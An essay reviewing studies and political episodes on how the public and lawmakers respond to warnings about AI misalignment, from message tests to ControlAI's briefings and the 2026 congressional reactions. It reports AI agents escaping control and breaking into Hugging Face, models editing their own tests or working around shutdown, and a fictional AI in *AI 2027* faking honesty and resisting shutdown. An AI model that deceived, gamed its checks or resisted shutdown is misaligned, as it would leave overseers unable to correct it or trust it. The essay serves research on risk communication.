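When Hoes announced the results on social media, she said that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects strongly to that phrase, but points out that any bias Hoes had was against the extinction warnings. That makes the finding somewhat more credible, since it counters a common complaint about those warnings.

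Critics can still argue that the distraction affects institutions. A review of research, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individual readers, but notes that they leave open the effects on research funding and regulators' attention. Distraction is more plausible in funding than in readers, who can worry about two problems at once, because money spent on one problem is unavailable for the other.

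### Jobs, children and the end of the world

People who worry about AI don't necessarily act on that worry. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, did not put AI in their top two.

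The poll took place before the Hugging Face incident, but it shows why campaigners want to know which messages move people to act as well as which ones worry them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would make the person most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, and which least likely.

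This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages. If they had rated each message out of ten, many would have given high marks to all of them. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, with each message appearing about three times, so the researchers could estimate how strongly people preferred one to another.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary says it came last "across all demographics".

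However, the scores only compare the messages with one another. A message about extinction could come last because it puts people off, or because it moves them less than the others do. Everyone in the test saw a message, so it can't show whether any of the 18 was better than none. Choosing a message in an online survey is also much easier than ringing a politician's office. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

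With only three messages on each theme, a single message can also change a theme's score. Mental health did badly mainly because of one message, in which someone said that AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning that people picked its other two messages as the best about as often as the worst. A better message about extinction might have scored higher, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than how they presented it.

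They suggest three reasons why warnings about extinction fail:

- People avoid thinking about their own deaths.
- People underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling.
- People pay less attention to dangers that have no connection with their own experience.

All three mechanisms come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that these apply to AI.

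In a footnote, they discuss a problem with the last reason. *The Day After* (1983), a television film about nuclear war, is one of their examples of fiction that moved the public, but its viewers had never lived through a nuclear war either. They reply that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that millions still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. On this account, fiction can mobilise people when they already know of something real that resembles what the fiction depicts.

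When Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test, people knew of no comparable example of an AI system escaping control. The Hugging Face incident happened nine months later, and the reactions in Engagious's second round are what this account would predict. Extinction might therefore no longer rank last, though people who are horrified in a focus group may not be willing to sign a petition. Testing the same 18 messages on a new sample would help settle this, especially with an added message about the incident.

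### Articles, arguments and stories

In an experiment published in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025, Americans read either a mock news article of just over 400 words about the benefits or the risks of AI, or only a definition. The two articles covered much the same subjects. On education, for example, the hopeful one promised personalised teaching, and the alarming one warned that students might never learn to write.

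The articles had much clearer effects than the single sentences in the Delaware experiment with pictures of Terminators. On a seven-point scale, the alarming article lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on areas such as jobs and health care by 0.80 points, and the hopeful one raised them by 0.40. The alarming article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the hopeful one had no clear effect on that support.

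This study had about 3,000 participants and, unlike the Engagious study, a control group. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to skim, so the comparison may overstate the effect on ordinary readers, who often stop after a paragraph. The alarming article also combined surveillance, unfeeling robots, serious errors and other concerns, so it is impossible to tell which of them worried people.

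Even a persuasive article can't raise support for rules much if nearly everyone already supports them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 86% of likely American voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, so the true figures may be lower, but they would have to be much lower before framing decided whether a majority wanted an off switch.

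The catastrophic-risk articles in the experiment by Hou and colleagues may also have led participants to see a chatbot as more human. Before and after reading, participants described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot. After reading about catastrophic risks, they used more language that treated the chatbot as human. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor they give, 2.671, is slightly smaller than another that they call weak. If the effect is real, a frightening text can encourage people to see a machine as a character even without mentioning a fictional AI.

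Unlike these experiments, a small pilot in Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* compared an explanation of misalignment with other ways of raising concern. Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts and asked how it had changed their views. The texts were a summary of experts' fears, an explanation of literal and instrumental goals, an analogy about an eight-year-old child, and a story about humanity gradually losing control of AI. Wilson scored the answers from −1 (less concerned or supportive) to 3 (much more so).

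| Text | Average change in concern | Average change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' fears | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Literal and instrumental goals | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Analogy with a child | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Story about losing control | 1.88 | 2.04 |

The story raised concern most and the explanation of misalignment raised it least, but with only 25 people reading each text, the differences could easily be due to chance. A fifth of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, who may have wanted to encourage him. People are also poor judges of how much a text has changed their minds. There was no control group, so nobody knows how many would have reported more concern after reading about something else.

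A reader can understand the argument and still think the danger is small, as the nurse did, so finding the same order in a larger study wouldn't mean that the explanation had failed. Wilson suspects that people are sceptical about AI risk because they don't understand it. He could have tested this by asking his readers to apply what they had read to a new case, but he asked only about concern and regulation.

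Stories have done well in other tests, for reasons unrelated to whether they explain anything. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which stories about one identifiable victim raised concern about AI slightly more than statistics did. The difference came almost entirely from how vivid people found the stories.

A story can also be about the reader. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants worked with an AI system to imagine how a distant policy problem would affect their own lives. One group imagined a day without satellites after an attack, which helped them notice connections between satellites, card payments and navigation that they hadn't thought of before. Their attitudes to satellite security moved by about half a standard deviation compared with those of people who had read an ordinary scenario.

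For cuts in science funding, the same comparison showed an effect of only 0.16 standard deviations. This may be because people had already made up their minds, since science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security. AI also gets a lot of coverage, so stories about it might have a smaller effect too.

Such stories might still reduce temporal distancing. The students in Budapest put AI disasters a century or two away, which is harder to do with a story about one's own bank card on an ordinary day. But some participants in the science-funding group agreed that patients can wait a long time to see a specialist without agreeing that cuts in science funding would be to blame. A story about an AI disaster might similarly persuade a reader that the hospital's computers could fail, but not that an agent would make them fail in pursuit of a target, which is the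 part that needs explaining.

### Denying, ignoring or using the likeness

No randomised experiment from 2026 appears to have compared the three obvious ways of handling the films: denying that AI risk is like them, leaving them out, and using them to explain it. In earlier experiments, Charli Carpenter compared the phrase "killer robots" with drier language, and Bingaman and her colleagues compared a picture of a Terminator with other pictures and with no picture. Neither tested what happens when a speaker mentions the film to reject the comparison, as Kelsey Piper did on the podcast.

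Andrew Butler's experiments with historical films suggest that a specific correction would do more than a general denial, which would do little. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) gives similar advice, based on research on how people picture AI. It describes the humanlike machine of science fiction as perhaps one of the most common pictures. It suggests that since it may be impossible to stop people from thinking of AI as human, it may be best to steer them towards a more accurate picture. This may be possible because people haven't settled on one picture. Participants described today's systems as "assistants", "proto-entities" and an "invisible friend".

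A direct test would be fairly simple. Everyone would read the same account of the Hugging Face incident with one of three openings:

- "This is nothing like *The Terminator*."
- No mention of any film.
- "This may remind you of HAL in *2001*, who also had a job to finish, but these agents wanted the answers to a test."

Researchers would need about 1,176 people in total to detect a small difference between any two openings. All three versions would describe the same incident, so researchers could tell whether mentioning a film makes any difference, which Engagious could not. They should also record how many people stop reading after the first sentence. If Mauricio is right about busy readers, mentioning a film would do harm by making them stop there, and an experiment that excludes everyone who didn't finish would miss this.

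### Acting without understanding

The table sets out what each test found about AI. A dash means that the published account gives no result.

| Framing | Comprehension | Concern | Support for rules | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders' warnings (Engagious, July) | – | Fairly convincing to liberals, not to conservatives | High, whether or not people feared a catastrophe | – |
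| Real incident, with "science fiction" acknowledged (Engagious, August) | – | Catastrophe seemed more plausible | Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly | – |
| Extinction headlines (Hoes and Gilardi) | – | Higher for extinction, no consistent fall for present harms | – | – |
| Messages on six themes (Trippenbach and colleagues) | – | – | – | Jobs and children highest, existential risk lowest |
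| Alarming news article (*Science Communication*) | – | Higher | Slightly higher | – |
| Articles on catastrophic risks (Hou and colleagues) | Only a quiz to exclude careless readers | Higher about AI's effect on society, unclear about losing control | – | – |
| Literal and instrumental goals (Wilson) | – | 72% said they were more concerned | 76% said they were more supportive | – |

Like AI Impacts' poll of arguments, these studies collected almost no data on comprehension. The people who ran them mostly wanted to change opinions or win support, so they didn't need to know whether anyone could explain why an agent might edit its own tests.

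Campaigners do not always need people to understand misalignment. A father who reads that a chatbot has harmed a teenager may sign a petition without learning anything about specification gaming. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this could be enough, because public anger about chatbots and children can produce laws that require independent audits and testing before release, and that impose legal liability. The same tests and audits could catch more dangerous failures.

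They admit that the anger might instead produce an age limit for chatbots and then fade. The father would have little reason to object, because an age limit deals with the harm he read about. It does nothing about an agent that games its instructions, but he would need to know that such agents exist and why they behave that way to see this, and the message about the teenager didn't tell him.

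## How policymakers respond

Lawmakers and their staff will write any law that follows a petition about chatbots and children. Whether they choose an age limit or tests that might catch an agent gaming its instructions depends partly on how well they understand the problem. They are also among the busy readers who Mauricio thinks may give up at the first mention of a time-travelling android. The evidence on how they respond to warnings about misalignment is thinner than the evidence on the public, and consists mostly of anecdotes about leaders, one campaign's account of its own meetings, and politicians' statements to reporters.

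### Two films at Camp David

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in early June 1983. In the film, a teenager looking for new computer games accidentally dials into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game called Global Thermonuclear War. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war, Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. A week later, Vessey told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

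Reagan's question about *WarGames* was almost the same one Matt Yglesias asked Kelsey Piper about *Terminator 2*, but Vessey looked into it before answering. The answer was yes partly because the screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation engineer who had been warning about break-ins to shared computers since 1967. The film led a president to ask the question, which Ware's own warnings had not done.

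But Reagan asked about only half the plot. After the boy hangs up, the computer continues the game and, without any hostility, tries to work out the real launch codes because it needs them to win. It does not distinguish the game from a real war. This illustrates a badly specified goal, and a step taken in pursuit of it, better than anything in *The Terminator*. Reagan's directive dealt with outsiders breaking into computers, not with computers pursuing the wrong goal. That was reasonable in 1983, when only the first was a real problem, but it means the episode is evidence that a film directed a president's attention, not that it taught him the misalignment argument.

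Forty years later, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. The villain is an AI called the Entity, which tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. Reed told the Associated Press in October 2023 that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

At most, the Tom Cruise film added to a concern that was already producing policy. The story appeared as Biden signed a long executive order on AI, but Reed's own words imply that Biden was already worried. Biden had also seen fake pictures of himself and heard what voice cloning could do, and his administration had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" nine months before the film opened.

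Nor does Reed's remark show what Biden thought would make an AI behave like the Entity. One part of the order required the developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. That rule would appeal equally to someone who feared a scheming supervillain and to someone who had worked through Stuart Russell's coffee robot. (Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

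Both anecdotes have survived because they are good stories. Presidents watch many films, and nobody writes about the ones they soon forget.

### 140 briefings in Britain

Most politicians hear about misalignment from someone who visits their office to explain it. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has given many such briefings in Britain. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez gave between September 2024 and February 2026, usually with a colleague. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only their staff attended the other 14. About two in five were with members of the House of Commons, and the rest were with the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

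An earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), estimated that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple jobs such as help with a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so hardly anyone in the office has time to read about AI. Many parliamentarians welcomed a 45-minute meeting in which they could ask "silly questions".

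The most useful detail in her account is that the politicians were surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive their users or resist being shut down, no engineer has programmed them to do so. They seem to have thought of AI as ordinary software, which does what somebody wrote. This mistake can't have come from *The Terminator*, because nobody programs Skynet to attack its makers either. A politician who had taken the film as a guide would have been less surprised, but would have had the wrong explanation.

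Other politicians did have a misconception that the films encourage. They assumed that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme. García Martínez recommends correcting this before making the main point, by explaining that a system can simply work out that the strategy its developer intended isn't the one that best serves its goals. Specific corrections of this kind worked in Andrew Butler's experiments with historical films. García Martínez also tells politicians that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that developers train a system on data instead of writing its abilities line by line.

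Neither post mentions science fiction. The obstacles in the earlier one are of other kinds:

- Some parliamentarians suspected that the heads of AI companies were exaggerating to attract investment.
- Some people had found chatbots unimpressive. A staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"
- Others thought regulation was hopeless, given that nobody had managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet.
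- One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous.

The closest thing to a complaint about fiction is a remark in the later post that politicians may at first find the issue "outlandish".

This is some evidence that the resemblance to films wasn't a common objection, but it has gaps. García Martínez says that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that an idea is stupid, so they would probably also avoid saying that it sounds like a film. She was writing advice for other campaigners, not counting reactions. People who found the subject ridiculous could also avoid meeting her. She advises writing repeatedly to anyone who doesn't reply, because she thinks most of them are just busy. She is probably right about most of them, but she couldn't tell them apart from someone who deleted her email because it reminded him of Skynet.

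### What the signatures show

At the end of a briefing, ControlAI asks the politician to support a public statement. When the group first showed the text to some staffers and MPs, all of them predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it. The mistake is a reason to be cautious about insiders' guesses about what politicians will find too strange.

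It is less clear how well the signatories understand the issue. García Martínez calls a public stance "a tangible, verifiable signal that they understand the issue". A signature does verify the stance, but an MP could sign because she followed the whole argument, because she trusts the scientists or because a friend in her party had signed. The word "extinction" appears in a sentence reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that the risk should be a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. The statement also praises specialised AI, says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation. It does not mention goals, deception or shutdown.

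The last reason evidently mattered. The first ten supporters were hard to get, but after 40 or 50, existing supporters introduced their colleagues and further signatures took less work. The share of briefed lawmakers who supported the campaign also rose, from about one in three in May 2025 to nearly one in two a year later, though the two figures may not count meetings in quite the same way. Perhaps the explanations had improved, but a longer list of respectable names and a year of alarming news could have had the same effect.

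lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain, and judged it among the fastest and most efficient they had found. Their assessment is only partly independent. They belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on the draft, all of which they disclose. They also publish enough figures for readers to check the claim. These are four of the campaigns that sought politicians' signatures:

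| Campaign | Aim | Signatures | Time | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

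ControlAI has won support quickly for a group with about three people briefing politicians in Britain, but other campaigns have had comparable success. The Big Ask gathered signatures faster, although it had far more staff and asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. The People's Pledge recruited 87 MPs in a year, while only about 46 of ControlAI's 125 supporters were MPs and the rest sat in the Lords or outside Westminster. But most of the public already wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge began, whereas hardly anyone was asking MPs about superintelligence in 2024.

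The speed of recruitment can't show whether the word "extinction" helped, because every politician saw the same statement. ControlAI could have tested this by preparing a second version without the word and choosing between the two at random before each meeting. With 140 meetings, the test would have detected only a difference of more than about 20 percentage points in the share who signed, but the staffers had predicted a big difference.

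Parliamentary speeches offer an easier way to look for understanding. García Martínez wants parliamentarians to be able to explain the issue in their own words, because constituents will ask them why they signed, and doing so would partly test their comprehension. Several signatories have since spoken about superintelligence in Parliament, and the Lords held two debates on it in January 2026. Somebody could read the official public transcripts of those debates and count how many speakers gave a reason why an AI might resist shutdown, how many only cited the experts and how many described a machine that becomes conscious.

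### Whether to begin with extinction

Other people who want AI regulated advise campaigners not to lead with extinction. They can cite the American test in which messages about jobs and children did best, and a March 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults. In that trial, the Social Change Lab, which studies protest and public opinion, measured how willing people were to act after reading about various harms from AI. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, lost jobs 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

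ControlAI's experience is consistent with this result. A member of the public who reads a page about extinction has nobody to question and nothing obvious to do about it, whereas a member of Parliament gets 45 minutes with someone who can answer objections, followed by a request that falls within her job. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez has mentioned the practical steps earlier in her meetings ever since.

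She starts with the experts' 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and hands over the list of people who signed it. Some politicians remark on the names they know, such as Bill Gates. Then she explains what worried the signatories. If she opened by saying "AI poses an extinction risk", the politician would ask how, and she would have to prove it on the spot as a stranger from a campaign group.

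The drawback is that the list includes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whom many people distrust on this subject. When a politician says that these men are only promoting their products, she replies that independent scientists have given the same warning, and that some employees gave up millions of dollars in company shares to speak freely. American politicians soon heard from an employee who had done something similar.

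### Congress in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, the researcher Steven Greenhut responded to in his column, posted his warning on X on 8 September 2026. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his shares when he left. Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that his warning got 142 million views on X alone. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within days.

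If politicians dismiss warnings because they resemble fiction, sceptics in Congress had every opportunity to do so. Coxon himself had described the technology as "basically out of science fiction" in a Fox News interview quoted by The Daily Wire.

The sceptics mostly talked about money. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it': Republicans scoff at apocalyptic AI warnings* (2026) quotes three Republican senators. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible for technology, saw "rent-seeking" by giant companies that wanted the government to "lock us into market dominance". Rick Scott recalled that when he was governor of Florida, businesses that asked for regulation really meant "I don't want any competition". Ted Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products to sell later. Stan's *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (2026) reports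 that in October another Republican senator, Bernie Moreno, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of an "alarmist approach" in the run-up to the company's public share sale.

A few quotations can't show how common each objection was, especially when they come from an article about suspicions of profit. But they do show that a politician who wants to dismiss a warning about AI can accuse the company of self-interest, which is a better excuse than *The Terminator* because it sounds shrewd and has some basis. The accusation doesn't fit Coxon well, because he gave up his stake, but it could still apply to the companies. Axios reporters who had been speaking to dozens of people inside the AI companies for months thought the insiders' fear was genuine. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also concedes that outsiders can't check such vague warnings.

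Cruz had not always sounded dismissive. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, he called the risk "scary as hell", according to Fortune (2026). He could be frightened of AI and suspicious of the companies' proposals for dealing with it without contradicting himself. A reporter who spoke to him only once would have described him as either worried or sceptical.

The politician who most resembles the town councillor is the senior Democrat on one House committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously. This lawmaker thought that Coxon was wrong and said that making such extreme predictions "usually undermines their credibility". This is dismissal in the strict sense, because the lawmaker judged the warning by how it sounded. No film prompted the dismissal, and leaving out "Terminator" would not have prevented it. The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI because "it would be a waste" for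 staff to spend time learning about the subject when the committee could do it for them. Even an excellent explanation of instrumental goals would not help someone in that position, because nobody in the office would read it.

After President Trump called the dangers of AI a "hoax", House Speaker Mike Johnson defended him by saying, "We've all seen this movie before." Johnson meant that the media get worked up about a catastrophe before every election, and was not comparing AI to a film. Anyone counting mentions of films in politicians' statements would therefore have to read the sentences around them.

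Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) summarises interviews by the news channel MS NOW in which more than a dozen Republicans took the risks of AI seriously. The senator who brought up a film, John Kennedy of Louisiana, was worried about "The Terminator risk", by which he meant that AI systems could become "an independent species that don't necessarily reflect human values" and stop working for people. This is better than most one-sentence versions of the argument, and the part about values is quite close to the researchers' worry. However, "species" suggests something that comes alive, and Kennedy didn't explain how the systems' values would come to differ from ours.

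Kennedy's bill for an AI kill switch failed in the Senate in September. *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (Lower, 2026) presents the defeat alongside Republican leaders' complaints about political fearmongering. The "Terminator" nickname may have made the bill easier to mock, but Senate bills often fail without any association with fiction.

### Real incidents and kill switches

Some members of Congress had been worried well before Coxon's post. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), the account published by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, contains only one reference to science fiction. Eric Burlison, another Republican, said admiringly that a company's automated factories were the closest thing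 to *Star Trek* he had ever seen. John McGuire feared, contrary to the usual worry, that a military AI might refuse to take lethal action because it had decided this was immoral.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, politicians could point to an event. Two days after OpenAI announced its part in the incident, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) gives OpenAI's admission as the reason for the bill. In August the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) published a letter to the heads of three AI companies. The letter also argued from events, adding that Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes.

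The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) imagines a rogue AI that disables air traffic control and locks out its operators, and says that "science fiction scenarios like this" inspired Lieu's bill. The piece appeared eight days after OpenAI's announcement. By then, AI agents had broken into another company's computers, and the bill's sponsors said that this was why they had acted.

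A kill switch is a good test of whether understanding misalignment arguments matters for policy. Anyone who has seen *The Terminator* can think of one. Someone who also understands instrumental goals will ask whether an agent with an unfinished task might work around the switch, as some models did in Jeremy Schlatter's experiment. They will also want the law to require tests for this. In March 2026 a cross-party group of British MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The politicians' public remarks give little sign of whether they have considered that an AI system might work around a shutdown, because reporters usually ask them if they are worried and seldom ask what they think would go wrong.

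### A forecast told as a story

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more readable. In the story, an invented company, OpenBrain, uses each of its AI systems to help build the next, while China steals one and tries to catch up. By late 2027 the company has evidence that its best system, Agent-4, is working against it. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company races on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone, and another in which it slows down and people keep control.

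Unlike *The Terminator*, the story explains where the machine's goals come from. OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mainly to succeed at difficult tasks. OpenBrain also tries to teach it honesty, but can't tell an honest system from one that has learned to look honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It is indifferent to people rather than hateful. A reader who followed this would know how training could produce such goals, which the best-known films leave out.

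*AI 2027* is open to Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection about invented details. Its title names a year, although Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, thought 2028 more likely by the time it came out. The project published its forecasts and assumptions separately from the story, but far fewer people read supporting material than read stories.

Critics mentioned the forecast's fictional form, though usually alongside other objections. Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told the New York Times that the forecast didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. The pseudonymous blogger titotal wrote a long critique of the mathematics behind the dates, rather than dismissing the forecast for sounding like a film. One complaint was that the model assumed growth that accelerates to infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts. titotal did not object to short stories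 about the future or to rough models, but did object to attaching weak models to a story and presenting them as rigorous research.

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper and worried about the dangers it describes. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

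The race with China is a large part of *AI 2027*, so Vance's response was fair. The race is also the part closest to a vice president's usual work, just as break-ins to military computers were the part of *WarGames* closest to Reagan's. Vance may have understood the rest. Douthat could have found out by asking him why Agent-4 turns against the company that built it.
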